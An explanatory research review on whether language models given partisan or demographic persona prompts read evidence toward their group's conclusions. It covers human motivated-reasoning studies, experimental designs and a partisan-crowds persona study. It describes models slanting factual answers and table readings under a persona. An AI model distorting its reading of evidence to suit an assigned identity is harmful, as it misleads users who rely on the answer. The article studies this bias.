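# Do language models given a political or demographic identity reason toward that identity's conclusions?

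## What is identity-protective reasoning, and what is a persona prompt?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A user can tell an assistant to answer as a particular sort of person, such as a Democrat or a retired Catholic schoolteacher from Ohio. Researchers call this instruction a persona prompt. It can shift a model's judgments of facts, news stories and arguments toward what people think the persona's group believes, and several experiments have measured this shift.

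Those experiments borrow their designs and much of their vocabulary from human psychology. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people handle evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they want to reach. When the aim is to keep their beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to, psychologists call it identity-protective cognition. Researchers dispute whether a model with a persona does anything comparable. The human findings come first here because the model results are compared with them, and because one of the best known has held up badly.

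### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Much of the later work starts from a distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals that the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Kunda counts both as motives because she defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She argues that both work in the same general way, by influencing which beliefs and rules of thumb people apply to a problem. People with an accuracy goal choose the ones that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal choose the ones that seem most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

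Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more to subjects without making any one answer more attractive, for example by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments to other people. In work by Tetlock that Kunda reviews, subjects who expected to justify their judgments of guilt in a simulated murder trial gave less undue weight to whatever they had read first. Telling subjects this had no effect if they had already seen the evidence and were about to give their verdict. Kunda concludes that an accuracy goal affects how people take in information. Accuracy goals do not always help. In another experiment, subjects who expected to justify themselves paid more attention to irrelevant details about a person and made worse predictions.

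Kunda argues that directional goals have limits too, because people want a belief they could defend to a neutral observer. They search memory for support and stop short of the conclusion if they cannot find enough. For example, a student who wants to think she will do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, and may build a small theory about why her temperament suits academic work. She does not notice that her search was lopsided, or that she could have made an equally good case for the opposite view. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrows from two colleagues. The student will usually give up her preferred conclusion if the evidence against it is strong enough.

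### Why a false belief can be useful to the person who holds it

Identity-protective cognition occurs when the conclusion a person wants is the one that prevails in their group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, offer it as an explanation for why the American public stays divided on many questions of fact despite good evidence, such as whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet. They propose that people understand the science well enough, but that group conflict makes it harder for them to use what they understand. A common alternative explanation is that people understand science poorly and tend to make quick, intuitive judgments.

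Kahan and colleagues argue that identity-protective reasoning can make sense for an individual even when it harms society. Consider someone in a town where nearly everybody holds the same view of climate change. If he is wrong about the climate, his mistake affects neither him nor anyone else, because one person's votes, purchases and conversations are too small to change the outcome. If he disagrees with his neighbours, he may lose their trust and possibly some of his income. It therefore makes sense for him to read the evidence in the way that keeps him in good standing. When everyone does the same, society is slow to agree on facts it needs to protect itself. This harms him too, but he cannot prevent it by changing his own mind, so his incentive stays the same. Kahan and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices ruin something that all the choosers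 share.

In the same paper, Kahan and colleagues say that the conditions for this are rare. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on most subjects people at every level of scientific skill reach roughly the conclusion the evidence supports. They also observe that people need only ordinary social knowledge to find out what their group believes. Scientific skill helps later, when someone wants to find reasons for the group's position that their peers could not have found themselves.

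### The skin cream and the handgun ban

If poor understanding causes the division, people who are good with numbers should be less divided over numerical evidence. If identity protection causes it, they should be at least as divided, and perhaps more, because they can use their skill to defend their group's position. Kahan and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2013 by giving a single problem to 1,111 American adults and measuring each person's numeracy, meaning their skill with quantitative information and their disposition to use it.

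In one version of the problem, medical researchers tested a new cream for skin rashes on one group of patients and left another group untreated. Subjects saw the four counts below and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who did not. The last column, which reveals the answer, was not part of the problem.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
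|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

The right way to read the table is to compare proportions. Among patients who used the cream, about three improved for each one who got worse, and among those who did not, about five did. On these figures, patients did better without the cream. Two shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. A reader can look only at the top row, see that 223 is far more than 75, and conclude that the cream works, which ignores the untreated patients. Or a reader can look only at the first column and see that 223 is more than 107. But 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not, so the raw numbers are not comparable, according to an explainer from McGill University.

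Kahan and colleagues chose the counts so that the shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59 per cent of subjects across all versions of the problem answered wrongly. In the skin-cream version, three quarters of subjects at or above the 90th percentile in numeracy answered correctly, but fewer than half of all subjects in the top half of the numeracy scale did.

Other subjects received the same four numbers with a different story. The rows stood for cities that had or had not banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns for whether crime went down or up. For each story, the researchers also made a second version with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer without changing the numbers. Each subject saw one table, picked at random.

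Suppose the number 223 appears under "increase in crime". A reader who takes a shortcut concludes that the ban backfired. The correct reading is that crime rose in a smaller share of cities with the ban (about 75 per cent) than without it (84 per cent). A conservative Republican welcomes the shortcut's answer and so has no reason to keep going. A liberal Democrat has a reason to look again, and will find the mistake if she is good with numbers. If the headings are swapped, the Republican is the one with a reason to look again. Kahan and colleagues therefore expected skilled partisans to do the hard calculation selectively, when the easy answer was unwelcome.

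On the skin cream problem, there was no meaningful difference between the political camps. On the handgun ban problem, people did better when the correct answer was identity-congruent, meaning that it supported what their side tends to believe. The congruence gap is the difference in accuracy between congruent and incongruent items. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated a gap of 25 percentage points among people who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among people who had answered seven. They took the increase as evidence for identity protection and against the view that the public simply lacks understanding. But the 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 4 to 36 points.

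### What the replications found

The experiment supports two claims that are often made together. The first is that partisans misread data that contradict their side's position, and the second is that skilled partisans do so more than unskilled ones. The second claim, known as motivated numeracy, made the paper famous. Later evidence has not supported the two claims equally.

The most demanding test is in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). When earlier studies failed to reproduce the result, the original team and others replied that small convenience samples do not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a probability sample of 2,355 people, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was good enough. They preregistered their plan, kept the original numbers, and added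 four topics to gun control: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

The results supported the first claim. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political identity. Differences in prior beliefs can produce a partisan gap without any wish to protect a group, but adjusting for what each person already believed about the topic reduced the gap only to 8.1 points. The results did not support the second claim. Numerate people were more accurate by nearly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed, with a gap of about 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and about 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among those above it. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original, and that effect was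 not statistically significant.

Other attempts mostly had similar results. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning, but no more of it among more numerate people. A 2017 guest post on the website of the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, discussed whether the study was a convincing replication. Stagnaro and colleagues also count *Interpreting politically charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) as a failure to reproduce motivated numeracy. The largest of these studies is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). According to a later summary by Yu and Opfer, it found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy among its 3,000 participants, but Stagnaro and colleagues class the result as mixed. In total, Stagnaro and colleagues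 list one independent success (in an Australian sample), six failures and three mixed results.

In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) also found no motivated numeracy when they sorted 1,000 adults from an online labour market by political identity. But when they sorted the same people by their earlier opinion of the specific question, numerate subjects made better use of data that agreed with that opinion than of data that did not. This held for the skin cream as well as for guns. Opinions about a skin cream aren't tied to a political group, so group loyalty is an unlikely cause. The finding needs some caution because Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and they registered the rest of their plan only after looking at 429 of the responses. Political identity was also only weakly correlated with opinions on guns in their sample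 (0.24), which makes the sample poorly suited to detecting effects of political identity.

The partisan gap does not appear in every study. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans read them equally well, even though these topics were about as politically charged as health questions get in the United States. A moderate partisan gap is still a fair expectation when people read numbers on a contested topic. A gap that grows with ability is a much less safe expectation, and researchers who give the table problem to language models should not treat it as the established human pattern.

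### How a persona prompt works

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes all the text so far as input and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Ordinary use of a finished model does not change its weights.

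A persona prompt is extra input to the model. Developers often put it in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's first message, but it can also go at the start of the question itself. Without a persona, the model computes P(answer | question), the probability of an answer given the question. With one, it computes P(answer | persona, question). For example, the model has learned from a lot of text by and about Republicans, so the word "Republican" near the start of the input makes some continuations more probable and others less so. The persona doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on the model after the conversation ends. Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on new examples, does change the weights.

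Suppose, using invented figures, that a model given the handgun table without a persona assigns a probability of 0.70 to the correct option and 0.30 to the wrong one. Adding "You are a Republican." to the start of the prompt changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. A researcher who asks the question a hundred times under each condition, and lets the program pick at random according to these probabilities, will count about 70 correct answers without the persona and 55 with it. Another researcher, who records only the more probable option, will find the correct answer both times and report that the persona had no effect. Results can therefore depend on how the researcher gets an answer from the probabilities as well as on the model.

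When the model writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes its final answer, the persona is part of the input for every token of that reasoning. It can affect which cells of the table the model mentions, whether the model works out the proportions, and how it describes the result. The reasoning then becomes part of the input for the final answer. A persona can also change the answer without leaving any visible trace in the reasoning, so we can't tell from a wrong answer alone where the persona influenced the model.

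Persona prompts range from a few words to a page. The shortest are single lines such as "You are a Republican." A detailed biography might read: "You are a 58-year-old woman from a small town in Oklahoma. You finished high school, keep the books for a building-supply firm and earn about $45,000 a year. You go to a Baptist church most Sundays. You call yourself a conservative, and you have voted for the Republican candidate in every presidential election since 1988." Some researchers write these biographies in the first person and take the details from the records of real survey participants.

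Researchers study persona prompts for several reasons. Some hope to use models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents and want to know how well they imitate people. Others are concerned with models as products, since companies and users assign personas to them every day, and a persona that changes how a model reads a table of data would be a practical problem. Models also let researchers assign political identity experimentally. Kahan and colleagues could randomly assign their subjects to a table, but not to a party. Real Democrats and Republicans differ in many ways besides politics, and in that sample the more conservative half scored slightly higher on numeracy. A model can answer the same problem as a Democrat, as a Republican and with no persona, each time without any memory of the last, which no human subject could do.

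A one-line persona prompt isolates the political label, but the model has to supply everything else about the person and may supply a caricature. A biography specifies more of the person, but it also introduces details such as age, religion, region and income, any of which might change the answers. Researchers can address this by writing a full biography and then changing only the words about politics. Any difference between the two sets of answers, beyond the ordinary variation from run to run, then comes from those words and what the model associates with them.

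## What would show that a persona reasons toward its group's conclusion?

Suppose a researcher gives a model the handgun table twice, once with a Democratic persona and once with a Republican one, and changes nothing else in the prompt. The figures favour the ban, and only the Democratic persona reads them correctly. The political label caused the difference, but it could have done so in at least four ways, only one of which closely resembles identity-protective reasoning in people.

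### Four explanations for a slanted answer

The persona may change how the model weighs evidence. A Republican persona might lead the model to compare proportions when the raw counts favour the ban, and to stop at the raw counts when they don't, as Kahan and colleagues expected of skilled partisans. The model would then make most of its mistakes on items whose correct answer conflicts with the persona's identity. It would also give the same evidence more or less weight if the researcher changed only which side the evidence helped.

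The persona could instead cause a baseline shift, a change in what the model treats as probable before it is given any evidence. A researcher can check for this by leaving out the table and asking the model whether handgun bans reduce crime. If a baseline shift is the only effect, the two personas should give different answers without the table, and adding it should move both answers in the same direction, by as much as the figures warrant.

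Another possible explanation is that the model imitates the group. Its training text contains many remarks about gun control by Republicans, and it may produce the reply a Republican would probably give. If so, the answer should depend heavily on the group's reputation and only weakly on the table. It should stay much the same if the researcher makes the numbers in the table more lopsided, and it may change if the prompt asks for the correct answer instead of the persona's.

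A model can imitate a persona and weigh evidence unevenly at the same time, because a faithful imitation of a biased reasoner would include the biased reasoning. If a model writes that the figures must leave out rural counties, and then rejects them, it may have picked up that objection from the way people argue. The objection can still affect how much the evidence counts in the final answer, and someone who relies on that answer is misled whether or not the model is only imitating. That difference does matter to the question of whether the model has anything like a motive, which accuracy scores alone can't settle.

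Lastly, the persona may just make the model worse at the task. The extra text might interfere with the arithmetic, or the model might associate the persona with people who are bad at it. If so, accuracy should fall on congruent and incongruent items alike, and on the skin cream problem as much as on the handgun problem.

### The congruence gap and the persona cost

Two measures help to tell a slant from a general loss of accuracy. If A is the share of items that a model answers correctly, then:

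Congruence gap = A(congruent items) − A(incongruent items)

Persona cost = A(no persona) − A(with persona), over all items

Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 table problems. The correct answer suits Republicans in 100 of them and Democrats in the other 100. The researcher runs the model first without a persona, then with the single line "You are a Republican.", and then with a page-long biography of a Republican.

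| | No persona | One-line persona | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer suits Republicans | 80% | 82% | 70% |
| Correct answer suits Democrats | 80% | 58% | 70% |
| All items | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Persona cost | – | 10 points | 10 points |
| Congruence gap | – | 24 points | 0 points |

Both personas lower the model's accuracy by 10 points. With the one-line persona, the model does worse only on items whose correct answer suits Democrats, and slightly better than before on the rest. With the biography, it loses 10 points on both kinds of item, as we would expect if the persona only made it less accurate. A researcher who reported only overall accuracy could not distinguish these results. A persona can also slant the model's answers without lowering its overall accuracy. If it raised accuracy to 90 per cent on congruent items and lowered it to 70 per cent on incongruent ones, overall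 accuracy would not change, but the congruence gap would be 20 points.

A large congruence gap makes general inaccuracy an unlikely explanation, but it does not show which of the other explanations is right. A model could get the same scores by weighing the evidence unevenly, starting from different beliefs or imitating a Republican.

### The Bayesian objection

Researchers who study people have long argued over how to tell uneven weighing from different prior beliefs. Their usual reference point is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, writes it in terms of odds:

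posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are how probable they think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the weight of the evidence, or how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In Kahan's account, politically motivated reasoning enters through the likelihood ratio, because people give evidence more weight if accepting it would bring their beliefs into line with their group's, regardless of its bearing on the truth.

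Two people can weigh the same evidence correctly and still disagree. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a claim. A believer who starts with odds of 4:1 (80 per cent) should move to 12:1 (92 per cent), and a doubter who starts with odds of 1:4 (20 per cent) should move to 3:4 (43 per cent). The doubter still thinks the claim is more likely false than true. A researcher who saw only the final answers might conclude that the doubter had resisted the evidence, even though the doubter's estimate rose by more (23 points against 12).

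Kahan also points out that someone who read the same evidence before the experiment has already taken it into account, so seeing it again should not change their beliefs. A model may likewise have already been trained on a well-known study.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that asking people how good the evidence is, instead of whether the claim is true, often does not solve the problem. They criticise two standard designs. In Outcome Switching, researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In Party Cues, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or an unfriendly source. Both designs change the subject's political motive, but they also change other things that affect reasoning. *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same researchers, explains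 one of these. A result that threatens someone's political identity usually also contradicts their existing beliefs about the specific issue, and such contradictions affect reasoning even where politics plays no part.

A second invented example shows how this can happen without bias or any wish to protect a group. Suppose the believer and the doubter read a report that the claim is true, and each initially gives the report an even chance of being sound. A sound report always gives the right answer, and an unsound one gives a random answer. The report's likelihood ratio is then exactly 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25), so the two people end at 92 and 43 per cent as before. By Bayes' theorem, they should also revise their opinion of the report, the believer to a 62 per cent chance that it is sound and the doubter to 29 per cent. They now disagree sharply about the quality of the same report.

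Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, generalizes the objection. In his mathematical model, people form beliefs partly to be accurate and partly to reach conclusions they prefer (directional goals). For every such person, a hypothetical purely Bayesian reasoner exists who would hold the same beliefs after seeing any piece of evidence. If people do form beliefs this way, researchers cannot detect motivated reasoning just by comparing how groups respond to information.

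Researchers can learn more by fixing the weight of the evidence in advance, as Tappin and colleagues did in *Bayesian or biased?*. They asked 501 American adults how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each answer they showed the word TRUE or FALSE, and they told people that this signal was right two times in three. Someone who began at 60 per cent and saw TRUE should move to 75 per cent. Political bias would mean moving too far after a politically welcome signal and not far enough after an unwelcome one. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct figures, and the researchers found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias.

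The same test would work on a persona, since a model can give a probability before and after a signal. One drawback, as Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, is that political information in ordinary life rarely comes with a stated chance of being correct.

Another approach is to keep the evidence the same and change what it implies for the group. Kahan describes an experiment in which people with pro-market views read about geoengineering, a technological response to global warming that would not require limits on commerce. They then rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger. A possible remedy is not evidence that the planet is warming, so prior beliefs about the climate do not easily explain this result. A persona experiment could similarly pair the same figures with different policy consequences.

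### Why asking what a table shows helps

The table problem avoids much of the Bayesian objection because solving it means judging what a set of figures shows, not what is true. The answer to the handgun table depends only on the four counts, so the believer and the doubter should give the same answer. A liberal Democrat can say that the table shows crime rising and still believe that bans work. A different starting opinion about guns therefore does not, by itself, explain a misread table.

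Prior beliefs can still affect the answer if a reader doubts her own calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader knows her arithmetic on such tables is right three times in four. Before working through the handgun table, she thinks the odds are 4:1 that it will show crime falling. She then calculates that crime rose. This result triples her odds of a rise, from 1:4 to 3:4, so she should conclude that she has probably made a mistake and answer that crime fell, even though her only aim is to be right. Her expectation is a poor guide because the experimenters chose the direction of the result at random, but she doesn't know that. *Overcoming ideology consistent biases* similarly notes that complex numerical data leave room for people to rely on what they already believe.

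The large American replication shows signs of this. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were about 6 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer agreed with their existing position on the topic, beyond any effect of political identity. Most of the partisan gap remained after the researchers adjusted for those positions. Prior beliefs may still explain more of the gap than the adjustment removed, because a stated position on gun control reflects only part of what someone believes about guns and studies of guns.

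Philosophers have also questioned whether a partisan gap on the handgun table amounts to motivated reasoning. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that the mechanism Kahan proposed gives people a strong motivation to reason but doesn't involve motivated reasoning. Partisans may differ only in whether they look past the easy answer, and neither side needs to twist the figures to reach a preferred conclusion. Researchers can look for the same pattern in language models by recording whether the model works out the proportions in its chain of thought, as well as whether its final answer is correct.

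### Comparing real facts with hypothetical ones

To tell whether someone has responded too little to evidence, a researcher has to know how much they should have responded. In a working paper, *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) took that standard from the participants themselves, asking them how much a fact would change their minds and then checking whether it did.

They surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine issues, including climate change, gun control and taxes on the top 1 per cent of earners. Each person dealt with five issues, chosen at random. For each issue, people first guessed a figure, such as how many of the past 20 years were the hottest on record according to NASA. Chance then decided which of three versions of the survey came next:

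- In the control version, people gave their opinion, for example on whether the government should take strong action against climate change.
- In the information version, they learned the true figure, which was 19, and then gave their opinion.
- In the hypothetical version, they said what their opinion would be if they learned that the figure was 19. They did not find out at that point whether it was. They also answered for two other values.

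People given the figure as a hypothetical expected to change their minds, and their answers differed clearly from the control group's. People given the same figure as a fact gave answers that were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Participants were assigned to versions at random, so the groups should have had similar prior beliefs, and differences in those beliefs cannot easily explain the different answers. The actual change fell furthest short of the expected change when the fact was unfavourable to the person's own side, which is what motivated reasoning would produce.

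Some of the gap could come from people overstating how much a hypothetical fact would change their minds, rather than from biased handling of the real fact. Lilley and Wheaton themselves suggest that people like to see themselves as open to new facts. However, exaggeration alone would not obviously explain why the shortfall was larger for unfavourable facts. Answering for three values in turn may also encourage people to vary their answers. The results mostly concern opinions about policy, so they show how far people moved, not whether they misread anything.

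At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton gave the true figure to people who had answered hypothetically. Most of the shortfall then disappeared on the exact question those people had answered, but it remained almost as large on a closely related question about the same issue. A week later, it had partly returned on the original question.

A researcher could run a similar comparison on a model given a persona, asking it in one conversation what it would conclude if a table showed crime falling, and giving it such a table in another. The two conclusions should match if the persona only shifts the model's starting beliefs, and differ if it makes the model weigh evidence unevenly. If the model is imitating people in the group, either result is possible, depending on whether it has learned that people claim to be more open-minded than they are.

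Little and Nunnari instead vary the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian reasoner should end with the same beliefs whatever the order, but a motive can affect only how someone processes the information that comes after it. In their first study, people learned which party's politicians supported a ballot proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. The order made no detectable difference. In the second study, people had to argue for or against a proposition. Those assigned to argue for it were more likely to say they would vote for it than those assigned to argue against it, by nearly 12 per cent if they learned their side before reading the information and about 7 per cent if they learned it afterwards.

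Researchers could place a persona line before or after the table in the same way. They would also need to run the test with neutral instructions, because prompt order can affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to identity.

### Controls that a persona study needs

Researchers need a no-persona condition to calculate the persona cost and to interpret the congruence gap. Suppose a model with no persona scores 84 per cent on items whose correct answer suits Democrats and 76 per cent on items whose correct answer suits Republicans. A Democratic persona that had no effect would show a congruence gap of 8 points, and a Republican persona that had no effect would show a gap of minus 8. Researchers should subtract this existing difference before attributing any of the gap to the persona. A non-political persona, such as a keen gardener, helps to separate the effect of the political label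 from the effect of playing a role at all.

The items should cross political slant with the correct answer. Tappin and colleagues took 16 statements from fact-checking websites and similar sources. Eight favoured Democrats and eight favoured Republicans, and half of each group were true. If every statement favouring Republicans had been true, a model that answered "true" to everything would have appeared to favour Republicans. Researchers who use tables can get the same balance by swapping the column headings. They should also change the numbers, since the original table has appeared in many places and a model may have learned its answer.

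Researchers should also vary the wording of the persona prompt. Unlike "You are a Republican," the prompt "Answer as a Republican would" explicitly asks for an imitation. If a gap appears only when the prompt asks for imitation, the model may just have followed the instruction. Testing several wordings of each kind, and reporting each result separately, would show whether a finding depends on one phrase. Researchers could also tell the persona to say what the figures show, whatever its own view, and check whether the gap shrinks.

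Finally, researchers need to count refusals. Models sometimes decline to answer political questions or to adopt an identity, and the missing answers may not be random. Suppose a persona answers all 100 congruent items and gets 80 right, but answers only 60 of the 100 incongruent items and gets 48 right. Among the items it answered, accuracy is 80 per cent for both kinds, so the congruence gap is zero. Counting refusals as failures lowers accuracy on incongruent items to 48 per cent and widens the gap to 32 points. The first calculation measures how accurately the model reads tables when it answers, and the second measures how often a user gets a correct answer. A study should report both, along with the number of refusals for each persona and each kind of item.

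## Do partisan personas give different answers to factual questions?

A persona can change a model's answers even when there is no table or article to misread. When asked for a plain fact, such as the US unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, the model has to answer from what it learned in training, and any difference between a Democratic and a Republican persona comes from the prompt. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this kind. It used gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and the open-source Vicuna-33B, both much weaker than current models. A peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title in 2024 (Chuang, Harlalka and colleagues).

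### The human experiment behind the study

The title and design come from *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019). Real partisans often give different answers to factual questions with political overtones. For example, Democrats and Republicans both tend to overestimate unemployment at the end of Obama's term, but Republicans do so by more. One theory of group discussion predicts that people who hear only from their own side will become less accurate, because the most partisan members are the least willing to change their answers and so pull everyone else towards them.

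*Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) describes how Becker and colleagues tested the theory on 1,120 people, half of them Republicans and half Democrats. They divided each party into 16 groups of 35. Everyone answered each question three times and earned more money for more accurate answers. In 12 of each party's groups, people saw the average answer of four others from their own party before they answered again. People in the other four groups saw nothing between rounds. The eight questions used in the model study come from two such experiments with four questions each. According to the news site Inverse, the two experiments had 2,240 participants in total, so 1,120 is probably the size of one.

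The theory was wrong about these groups. After people saw what others in their party thought, the average answer in each party moved closer to the truth, and the two parties' answers moved closer together.

This can happen only if the less accurate members change their answers more. Suppose the true figure is 5 and three people guess 6, 8 and 16, an average of 10. If each moves halfway towards the average, they end at 8, 9 and 13, which still average 10. But if the first person is confident and stays at 6, the second moves halfway to 9, and the third goes all the way to 10, the average falls to about 8.3, although nobody has learned anything new about the subject. An earlier experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), on questions such as how many sweets are in a jar, found that accurate people do revise their answers less.

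The payment matters here because it gave Becker's participants what Kunda calls an accuracy goal. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker points out that his participants wanted to be accurate, and that a group that wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently.

### Replacing the people with personas

Chuang and colleagues replaced each participant with an agent, a copy of the model that played one person and kept a record of its earlier answers. Each group had 35 agents from the same party. Each agent answered the eight questions in three rounds, and between rounds it received the average answer of four other agents in its group. The researchers ran the procedure 12 times for each party.

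Chuang and colleagues compared two kinds of persona. The short one read "A typical Democrat in the USA" or the Republican equivalent. All 35 agents in a group shared it, so their first answers differed only because the model picks words partly at random. For the detailed personas, GPT-4 wrote 35 biographies for each party. One describes a 67-year-old retired teacher from Portland, Oregon, a strong Democrat who cares about health care and the environment and enjoys birdwatching. The researchers ran each kind of persona with and without an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

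Besides giving the persona, the prompt described the task as a game in which a more accurate final answer would earn more money, as in the human experiment. For five of the eight questions, it also included a belief about the subject that the agent was supposed to hold. On unemployment, Democratic agents were told they thought Obama had done a good job of reducing it, and Republican agents that he had done a poor one.

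These added beliefs appear in an appendix to the 2023 version, and the main text does not discuss them. They are a serious complication because a difference between the two parties' agents could come from the party label, the stated belief or both. The appendix also seems to contain a mistake. On the question about unauthorized immigrants from Mexico, the belief listed for Republican agents concerns the military budget.

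### How the study measures partisan bias

The eight questions use different units, so Chuang and colleagues first turn each group's average estimate into a percentage error:

error = 100 × (average estimate − true value) / true value

They then compare the two parties:

partisan bias = (Republican error − Democratic error) × s

The value of s is +1 if Republicans had the higher error on that question in the human experiment, and −1 if Democrats did.

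For the unemployment question, the true value is 4.9 per cent and s is +1. Suppose, with invented estimates, that Republican agents answer 7.35 per cent on average and Democratic agents answer 5.88. The Republican error is 50 and the Democratic error is 20, so the partisan bias is 30. This means the gap between the parties is 30 per cent of the true value and runs in the same direction as among real partisans.

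For military spending, s is −1 because Democrats tend to give higher estimates than Republicans. In 2016, 15 cents of every dollar the federal government spent went to the Department of Defense. If Democratic agents answer 24 cents and Republican agents answer 18, the errors are 60% and 20%, and the bias is (20 − 60) × −1, or 40. If Democratic agents answer 18 cents and Republican agents answer 24, the bias is −40.

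A negative value therefore means that the personas disagreed in the opposite direction to real Democrats and Republicans, not that they were neutral or more accurate. An average near zero can also hide large biases, since a bias of 40 on one question and −40 on another would cancel out.

The overall figure is an average over the five questions on which real partisans differed. It covers all three rounds, including answers that agents gave after seeing other agents' estimates, so it does not measure the baseline shift alone.

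### Which personas answered like partisans

The table shows the partisan bias in each condition. The last column shows how much the groups' average percentage error changed from the first round to the third, where a negative number means the groups became more accurate.

| Who answered | Partisan bias | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.35 | −33.16 |
| ChatGPT, biography, no chain of thought | 5.23 | −7.59 |
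| ChatGPT, biography, chain of thought | 3.37 | −1.08 |
| ChatGPT, one line, no chain of thought | −24.91 | −3.11 |
| ChatGPT, one line, chain of thought | −22.20 | −2.07 |
| Vicuna, biography, no chain of thought | 4.36 | −0.68 |
| Vicuna, biography, chain of thought | 5.68 | 2.87 |
| Vicuna, one line, no chain of thought | −0.14 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna, one line, chain of thought | 3.94 | 0.59 |

When ChatGPT's partisan personas were given biographies, their answers differed in the same direction as people's, but by less than a sixth as much. Chuang and colleagues call this a human-like partisan bias. The results for individual questions, shown here for personas with biographies but no chain of thought, make that description hard to accept.

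| Question | True value | Bias in people | Bias in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, December 2016 | 4.9% | 23.4 | 3.9 |
| Tax revenue as a share of the economy, 2010 | 14.6% | 12.0 | −7.1 |
| Military share of federal spending, 2016 | 15% | 37.7 | 25.8 |
| Change in unauthorized immigrants from Mexico, 2007–2016 | −27.8% | 79.8 | 3.2 |
| Change in the unemployment rate under Obama | −46% | 13.9 | 0.2 |

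Almost all of ChatGPT's bias comes from the question about military spending. On the other four questions, its average bias is close to zero, while the average for people is about 32. On the unemployment rate, real Republicans and Democrats differed by about 1.1 percentage points and the personas by about 0.2. On taxes, the personas differed in the wrong direction. The personas' gap on immigration is also small, but if their prompts matched the appendix, the Republican personas were given a belief irrelevant to that question.

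One-line personas made ChatGPT's answers differ much more, and in the opposite direction to people's. Military spending may again be responsible. In the run that Chuang and colleagues used as a starting point for fine-tuning, the bias on that question was −78, meaning that the Republican side gave much higher estimates than the Democratic side. The model may associate Republicans with a strong military, and so with large military budgets. Real partisans seem to reason differently, since people who believe the country spends too much on something tend to guess that it spends a lot. If this explanation is right, the one-line persona led the model to reproduce a loose association with the party instead of the party's actual beliefs.

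Vicuna did not show this reversal. Its bias was small in every condition, and indistinguishable from zero with a one-line persona and no chain of thought. A biography moved the bias in the human direction for both models, but by 26 to 30 points for ChatGPT and only 1.7 to 4.5 points for Vicuna. The paper's summary figure of 15.48 points is an average of these effects and describes neither model well.

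Chain of thought did not change the bias consistently in Chuang and colleagues' table. For ChatGPT with biographies, the bias was smaller with chain of thought (3.37) than without it (5.23). It rose in the other three comparisons, by between 1 and 4 points, and the average of all four changes is about 1.6 points. Chuang and colleagues write that step-by-step reasoning made the bias more human-like across both models and all conditions, by 13.64 points, but the table does not support this. These results give little reason to think that written reasoning either corrects a partisan persona or makes it more partisan.

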